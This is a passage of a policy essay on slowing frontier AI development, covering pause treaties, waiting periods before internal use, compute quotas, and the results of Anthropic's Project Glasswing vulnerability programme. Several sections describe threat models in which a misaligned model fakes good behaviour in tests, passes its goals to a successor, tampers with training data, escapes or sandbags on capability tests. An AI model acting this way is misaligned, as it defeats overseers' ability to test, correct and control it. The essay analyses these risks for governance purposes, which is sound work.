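He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This arrangement is more realistic than asking governments to agree to an indefinite halt, but it leaves the hardest question, the conditions for relaxing the limits, until after they have signed.

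### Pausing before there is a treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland argues that stopping AI research and development now would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The two countries would then negotiate either the MIRI treaty or the group's own Plan A. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing the race, while their government tried to slow China down.

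Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. A domestic slowdown alone therefore can't be enough. A weakness in his order of steps is that a Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have reason to prolong the talks, so the Americans would need to decide in advance when to abandon them. Plan A would also have to last. As Gan summarises it, the countries would agree in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. That five-year pause is about twice as long as the longest period in his example.

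A company could also stop on its own. In late 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against campaigners who urge AI companies and their staff to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, but replies that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

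In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a more limited version. One leading company would announce that it had stopped capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than agreeing on a definition with competitors. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some of its lead but keep its researchers and customers.

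The mathematician Olle Häggström wants AI companies to stop unconditionally. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He wrote that the proposal in Amodei's first essay on pacing amounted to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop.

After the second essay, Häggström (2026) revised the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic had promised to wait 14 days for each new frontier model. Häggström supposes that six generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and that no progress happens during the waits. The promised waits would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same generous assumptions, the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days, considerably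 more than the metaphor suggests.

Slowing development makes developers' tests more useful if those tests can give warning shortly before a model becomes uncontrollable, because developers then have a better chance of stopping in time. If a model can become uncontrollable before any test reveals the danger, a slowdown mostly delays the loss of control.

### Is a pause "infeasible and undesirable"?

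Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The two sides disagree less about feasibility than they seem to. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought a real pause would require several companies and countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules they could verify. The MIRI treaty is an attempt to write those rules. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September. Aguirre (2026), writing for the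 Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed the call but said the situation needed practical solutions.

A halt is difficult partly because countries lack the legal powers, technical tools and institutions to monitor AI development and stop it on demand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls these an "Off Switch". Governments could start building one without deciding to use it, so someone who shares Amodei's doubts about a pause today could still support building it. Amodei's own proviso that Anthropic would stop gives him a reason to support it too.

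Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, like the race argument in general, is a weaker objection to a halt that also binds China. But Scher and colleagues, who propose such a halt by treaty, acknowledge that one drawback would be the loss of the American lead.

The loss of AI's benefits is a more serious problem for a moratorium. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be difficult to restart, so a pause would probably become an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress. Supporters of a halt can hardly dismiss this, since Scher expects investment in the affected research to shrink and counts that as one reason a ban would work.

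Carlsmith's threshold for a worthwhile delay is a cut in risk of 0.1 to 1 percentage points per year of delay, so a 20-year halt would need to cut risk by 2 to 20 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% could accept such a halt if they give great weight to future generations, but not if they count only people alive today. A pause of a few years is much easier to justify.

Amodei's belief that developers can build AI safely matters most, because he would give up his other two reasons for continuing if he lost it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. Amodei would continue until he had grounds to think safety impossible, while supporters of a moratorium would wait until someone had shown it was achievable. Because there is little evidence either way now, the choice between these defaults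 largely determines whether one supports a moratorium.

### Staged release: a supplement or false comfort?

Most supporters of a moratorium don't object to restricting access in itself. Alaga and Schuett included restricted access in their pause, and Lifland wants governments to be able to block both releases and internal use, despite "many huge problems" with judging the risks. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually secure critical computer systems, but expect a dangerous period in which attackers have the new capability and defenders haven't finished securing those systems. Giving defenders early access could shorten that period.

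Advocates of a moratorium don't think staged release is enough, because it may not help against biological weapons and does nothing about a misaligned model inside the company. A developer that cites its vetted users as evidence of caution may therefore be reassuring the public about the smaller danger.

Alexander wants to preserve the option of a "Plan C", which is very close to contained research. Under this plan, safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make their strongest models safer, and release them only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that this is functionally the same as racing for national dominance, because in both cases the people building dangerous AI justify it by saying "we are the good guys". Delaying the release doesn't answer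 his objection, which is to the race that comes before it.

Access rules would still be necessary during a halt. Under the MIRI treaty, companies could keep running their existing models, including those that find software flaws, and would have to decide who may use them.

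## The case for slowing what laboratories do with their own models

Under contained research, a laboratory may use its newest model internally as soon as training ends, and restrictions apply only to release. Some researchers and executives want limits on internal use first, because they think a laboratory takes a greater risk when it uses an unreleased model to build the next one than when it sells the model.

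Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argued for slowing what laboratories do with their own models in *Beware delaying public deployment* (mid-2026). He describes an AI takeover as a cycle of two steps. A company first uses a model internally for AI research to help build a stronger one. It then releases the stronger model, which takes over if it can and wants to. Otherwise, the company uses that model for AI research and the cycle repeats.

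Lifland thinks release is the wrong moment to intervene, even though the catastrophe in this story follows one, because the model that did the research largely determines the goals of the model it helped to build. A misaligned model in charge of AI research could pass on its own aims, and a safety test months later might come too late. Similarly, a small group of people with sole use of a powerful model could make its successor loyal to them.

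Lifland also doubts that a company could hold back a misaligned superhuman model once it existed. The model might fake good behaviour in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competition would push the company to use something so capable. Even if the company resisted, the model could escape or someone could steal its weights.

Internal models often have weaker safeguards too. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

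One reply is that a company can watch a model more closely on its own computers than among millions of customers. Lifland accepts that internal use may help a company judge whether its model is aligned, but he would start with lower-stakes work than AI research. His argument also assumes that one model can shape the next. The model's influence is limited while people still choose the training data and check the code, but it grows as the company hands over more of the work.

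This handover is already under way. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

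### From an open letter to a speed limit

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable option to pause. The next month, staff at the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. It argued that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone.

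More than 1,000 employees signed. *DW11's Shortform* (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders among them. No chief executive had signed at that point.

Amodei went further in September and said that companies must slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

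He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way and researchers would have had little to study. Today's models show many of the problems that alignment research has to solve, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such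 evaluators.

OpenAI has supported pacing in general terms. Millar (2026) reports in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that Altman endorsed Amodei's call. OpenAI's account on X had also shared the employees' letter. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. But none of these steps commits OpenAI to a waiting period before it uses a new model for research.

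### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI:

| Principle | What companies or regulators would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents. |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models. |
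| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators with roughly an employee's access check whether safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes. |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. |
| Pacing the frontier | Models may pass certain levels of capability only if safety and security improve to match. |

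He also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies that complied with the federal law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

Amodei's principles differ from existing law mainly in timing, because they would slow internal use as well as public release. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report before a developer releases a frontier model to the public, and the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers who want to put powerful models on the European market. Lifland worries that such rules delay release but leave internal use largely unrestricted, widening the gap between the models available inside laboratories and those available to the public. Liability for harm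 could have the same effect, because internal use rarely harms outsiders directly.

Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but objects to Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei wants Anthropic to set a good example that recruits and customers will press other companies to follow. He thinks this works best when the company is in the lead, though he admits that a leading company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that if Anthropic's own precautions are inadequate, getting rivals to copy them does little to justify the race.

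### How a waiting period would work

Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a regulator might enforce this. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. For each checkpoint that it wanted to use, a company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. The clock would then start, and the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until it ran out. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work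 together, take longer to find.

The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking this too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the pause, which could cause a sudden jump when training resumed. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

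A company might try to avoid the rule by improving its model in many steps, each too small to count as a significant advance. annawang would therefore compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so the small steps would add up and the rule would eventually apply.

It is harder to decide what the company may do with the model in the meantime. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models' capabilities in the first 14 days after training. This seems to leave staff free to use it for other work, but some of that work, such as fixing the software that runs experiments, may also speed up capability research. annawang's rule is easier to enforce because it bans everything except safety testing, but it would also stop alignment researchers from using the best model for their other work. The AI Futures Project would exempt safety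 research and monitoring if possible, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that this moved the start from November to January. Lotz reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

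The weakness of a fixed wait is that it ends whether or not the tests have gone well. Under this rule alone, a company could find a serious problem on day 59 and start using the model two days later. The wait therefore needs to be combined with Amodei's other proposals, especially giving the government power to block internal use.

### How much time it would buy

A waiting period delays progress by much less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, the work researchers do during a 60-day wait would have taken 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 days with the new model, so the wait delays them by 20 days. Over six generations of models, the total delay is 120 days.

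More generally, a wait of *W* days delays research by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days if the new model multiplies the speed of research by *s*. A 60-day wait causes a delay of 10 days if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, and 30 days if it doubles the speed. Häggström's calculation assumes that progress stops completely during each wait, so it gives three times the delay of the 1.5-fold example.

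The simple sum comes close to the results of a much more detailed model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones: an AI that can fully automate AI research and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

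| Measure | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later, for waits of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months later, for waits of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

Lifland puts the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the same delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right. Anthropic may lose customers if a six-week delay lets a competitor launch first, but its researchers keep improving their methods during the delay and can use those improvements when training starts.

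These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions in the AI Futures model. In the model, computing power grows at a fixed rate of about 180% a year, however fast AI improves, and AI gets better at judging which experiments are worth running at about the same rate for all kinds of research. In Lifland's calculation, the 60 to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in an AI model, which he considers generous. His figures are medians of wide ranges.

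ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much one assumption can matter. He built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test score reflects real value, which is harder to measure. The date at which AI can outperform top experts at nearly everything then moves from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month difference is far larger than the effect of a 60-day wait.

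The AI Futures Project points out a useful property of such rules, that they have the most effect when progress is fast. If AI hardly speeds up research, the wait causes little delay. But if a laboratory starts to produce new models every few weeks, its researchers will fall several generations behind. If they are three generations behind, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, the newest model would make research about 3.4 times as fast as the one they are allowed to use, and a 60-day wait would set them back about 42 days. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

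Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants. By the simple calculation, delaying progress by a year would require a wait of about six months per model. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which by the same calculation would delay progress by about a year and a half. Amodei's proposed law could also cause a delay that long, but only if the agency used its power to lengthen the wait.

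Six waits of 60 days would also give safety teams 360 days to test new models before anyone used them to build the next ones, while setting progress back by 120 days. The testing time matters a great deal if most dangers show up within two months of testing, and much less if a model can hide them.

An American rule could also let foreign rivals catch up. MIRI's researchers think the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to do so, and a four-month delay is a large part of that. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and the AI Futures Project adds that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less to distil or steal.

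### Reserving computing power for customers

The AI Futures Project has also proposed limiting the computing power available for research. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and another 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The rule would cost the company less than a moratorium because it could keep earning money from its existing models.

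This would be a big change for Anthropic. A leaked investor letter from the fund Situational Awareness estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. It also estimated that Anthropic's staff and systems accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage that cites these figures.

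Regulators may not be able to tell safety research from capability research, because many experiments contribute to both. The safety quota addresses this problem by having the regulator mostly check that the company has published the work. A company that used the quota to improve its models would pay for the research and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5% quota, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the quota if it worked.

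Companies could also exploit the customer quota. A company could sell computing time to a partner, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. Or it could train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and give auditors extensive access to the company's systems.

Another difficulty is that a fixed percentage of a company's computing power grows as the total grows. If the total increases by 180% a year, 5% of next year's total will equal 14% of this year's. A company could therefore expand its capability research by building more data centres, provided it had enough customers for the rest of the computing power. Better methods would also let it do more with the same share. The regulator would have to keep tightening the quota, and the AI Futures Project wants it to do this by tracking how fast models improve.

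The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a constant quota gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and models can help more with safety research. A rule that restricts research to older models is better timed because it slows progress more at higher levels of capability.

### Measuring the pace

Regulators need a measure of progress to know whether these rules are working. Computing power is the easiest to count, but it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

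The alternative is to test what models can do. The AI Futures Project suggests a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale. The regulator would test internal models as well as public ones, and keep some tests secret so that companies could not train for them. A company might still deliberately train its model to underperform. Auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and by checking the company's records for signs that it had done this.

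Capability is only a rough guide to danger, since a strong model with good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them. The AI Futures Project therefore also describes a system in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government sets a maximum. In its example, an unrestricted takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, a 40% risk is roughly 1% per company per month. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

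Probably no one can estimate such risks well enough to enforce a limit. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making the models safer. Even with full access to a company, evaluators can lack a standard for judging it.

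This is a serious problem for Amodei's fifth principle, which requires someone to decide whether safety has kept up with capability. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. A wait or a quota may slow some harmless work, but an auditor can check compliance now, without a solution to measuring risk.

### Opening internal models to rival laboratories

Under a proposal called internal model transparency, a laboratory that started using a model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at other laboratories. This requirement would change companies' incentives instead of limiting their research directly.

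Suppose one laboratory has the best coding model and another has the best scientific data. The first can normally use its model to speed up research in every field, and so overtake the second in science too. If both can use the coding model, the second laboratory can combine it with its own data and build the better scientific model. The first then gains less from automating AI research, and has more reason to invest in something it doesn't have to share. Companies value this advantage. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI staff used Anthropic's coding tool.

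Rival safety teams could also examine models that outsiders now never see, and no company would have sole use of the strongest model. The government would not have to judge whether a model was safe, but it would have to stop companies from giving rivals a weaker version or charging a price nobody would pay.

The main objection is that the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind would get better tools. A slowdown might then be harder to arrange because more companies would be close to the frontier. Companies would still want strong coding models because customers pay for them. If the rule covered only American laboratories, Chinese ones could continue to automate their research. If it covered both, American companies would have to give Chinese researchers the models that the US government accuses Chinese developers of copying. The proposal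 is therefore more convincing as a way to keep one company from dominating than as a way to slow AI down.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

The most direct way to reverse contained research is to make companies release a model before they use it to build another. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research. He calculates that Anthropic's internal models have been well ahead of its public ones for most of the year. He concedes that the rule would not slow AI enough by itself, but thinks it is clear and would let companies keep earning money.

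Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes adding to Amodei's waiting period a requirement that a model be in public use for at least 90 days before its developer can use it to build a successor. Companies could still take time to prepare safeguards before release. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, had also been available to the public.

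Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model has even less reason to let that model build the next one. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, they probably can't catch a group of agents tampering with the training data for future models. He considers the data centre where AI builds its successor the most dangerous place to use an untrustworthy model.

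He also expects the internal-public gap to grow unless someone intervenes. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model for tasks that AI research doesn't require, such as making presentations. All this slows its internal work. Releases may also become unpopular as models start to replace office workers. A company that expects to reach superintelligence soon also has less reason to care about revenue from today's models. Even a constant gap in months would mean a larger gap in capability as progress accelerated.

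Patel's argument is weaker for misuse than for misalignment. A company has to protect a public model against anonymous users who may be criminals, but it can choose and supervise its own staff. It could reasonably decide that a model was safe with a few hundred engineers but too dangerous for everyone else. Public release therefore raises some problems that internal use does not, contrary to what Patel suggests. His point about monitoring is stronger, since a company needs reliable monitors in both cases.

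AdamYedidia supports the rule but doubts that 90 days without trouble would show that a model was safe for AI research. A misaligned model might behave well with customers and wait for a better opportunity. Patel suggests that public models might refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to catch up. But then the public trial would not test the model on the task that worries him most.

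Lifland reaches almost the same rule. He thinks companies should release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for research. More generally, he recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Outsiders could then see what AI can do and react in time, and more safety researchers could study and use the best models.

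He concedes that delaying the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the risk of misuse in the short term. He finds the effect over the next one to five years unclear, because release also helps people understand the dangers and lets more defenders prepare. He also concedes that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than attacks on computer systems, although developers can refuse dangerous biological requests with less harm to defenders. He accepts that, for misuse alone, the best strategy might be to keep public models well behind the most capable ones to give defenders the largest advantage. But that would be expensive and require discipline, and society could be unprepared for a sudden jump in public capabilities later.

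Lifland thinks the biggest drawback of release may be that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Other companies can use the model for their own work or train on its answers, which shortens the time before dangerous systems arrive and reduces the leader's advantage. He guesses that the benefits are greater, but says he is far from confident. Blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research would reduce the problem, but it would also make those models less useful to outside safety researchers.

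Lifland applied this reasoning to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally since 24 February 2026. He tentatively thought Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because he did not think it posed a significant risk of global catastrophe. Early access for selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, did not change his view, because he guessed that it misses most of the benefits of a public release.

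## Does early access for defenders make everyone safer?

Supporters of restricted release say defenders will get a dangerous capability first, use it to find and fix weaknesses, and be ready when attackers get something similar. Lifland guessed that early access for selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, has run for eight months, long enough to compare the supporters' claim with results, at least for software.

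### Project Glasswing from April to October

Anthropic announced the model and the programme together on 7 April 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, described the programme as an attempt to strengthen the defences of some of the world's most critical systems. Besides the $100 million in usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. The credits for running the model were worth 25 times as much as the money given to help volunteers deal with the results.

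Mythos Preview's first discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers patched both flaws.

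By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic reported that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later, so the first partners had nine weeks with a Mythos-class model before the public got one, and the new partners had one. The partners' advantage lasted longer than that, because Fable's safeguards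 kept most users from searching for flaws until the autumn.

To help defenders without giving them the model, Anthropic also began using Mythos 5 in August to scan customers' code and sending them only the results (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). In October it moved the Glasswing partners into the highest tier of its verification programme.

### How many flaws maintainers fixed

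VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has published the harshest assessment of Glasswing. Its researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's ledger of flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by then, so about 0.6% were marked as fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure".

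Anthropic had not replied when Poireault's article appeared. But according to its public dashboard, also updated on 2 November, maintainers had patched more flaws, 629 of the 5,087 reported to them (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts in *Glasswing* and found that the 629 include all of the 217. The ledger omits a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, which is probably why it still lists many patched flaws only as reported.

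The difference between the ledger and the dashboard matters most for the trend. Garrity found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had noted 421 patches on the dashboard in September, and that total rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves the dashboard's early figures from May.

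| Date (2026) | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share of reports patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 18% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The September figure for reports comes from adding up entries in the ledger, so it is less certain than the others. The share patched fell in the autumn because Anthropic reported flaws much faster than before, and maintainers have had little time to address the newest reports. Even so, at about 100 patches a month, they would need more than three and a half years to work through the 4,458 reports still open.

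Many of those reports will never need a patch. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, and says these may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. According to Poireault, he had analysed 34 of them by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity.

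Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The claim of 10,000 serious flaws among partners may also be inflated if it relies on similar ratings.

However, the ledger leaves out most of what Glasswing was for. Cornelißen points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without those flaws appearing in the ledger. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217 in Garrity's headline. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. But it isn't known how many of those fixes depended on Mythos.

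A publicly available model also worked well when the owners of the code could fix it themselves. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from Anthropic's reports. The businesses may have had easier flaws to deal with, but this suggests that being able to change the code can matter more than having the strongest model.

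### Why patching sets the value of a head start

Once a flaw is found, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, report it privately, and design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the update. Mythos made finding flaws much faster, but people still do a lot of the remaining work.

Suppose a project's maintainers can fix two flaws a week and receive 100 valid reports during a six-month head start. They will fix 52 and leave 48 open. If a stronger model finds 200 flaws, they will still fix 52, and attackers who later get a similar model will have 148 left to find. Finding more flaws helps if it lets the maintainers fix the most dangerous ones first. Otherwise, the extra reports add little protection until someone can act on them.

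Patching delays appeared early. In May, Anthropic wrote that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity bug, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic noted that the usual 90-day period for fixing them had not yet ended and that its count probably missed some unannounced patches, but it acknowledged that it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company withheld details outsiders needed to check its claims.

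By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports after this review. Duplicates account for part of the difference, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. This delay is dangerous because a list of real, unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service meant to speed up reporting by sending unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. Maintainers then check the reports instead of Anthropic. The service's guide, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service therefore helps well-staffed projects most, while the others fall further behind.

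More careful reporting may work better. Cornelißen's own group runs a much smaller search for flaws, checks every finding before reporting it, and includes a demonstration that the maintainer can reproduce. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These results are small in scale and self-reported, but they suggest that maintainers can act on good reports if they don't receive too many at once.

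AI can help with the later steps too. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos to write patches and to check new code before release. If models become good enough at reviewing and testing patches, the bottleneck could move to installation, which a model's developer can do little about. Once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to help them find the flaw. Organisations that update quickly become safer, but those that update slowly may be in more danger than before.

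### The PHP flaws

A race of this kind took place in October 2026 involving PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws that PHP's developers fixed on 21 October. In one, a request that used up PHP's memory allowance at a particular moment could leave half-prepared data behind. PHP might later treat this data as valid, which let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

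Researchers found bugs in PHP in 2024, but the developers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to turn the bugs into working attacks. Defenders had known about the bugs for two years, but this didn't help them because they hadn't written a patch.

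Calif reported its findings privately, and the PHP Foundation spent months helping the largest web hosts prepare before the public release. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus delayed one of the fixes for months.

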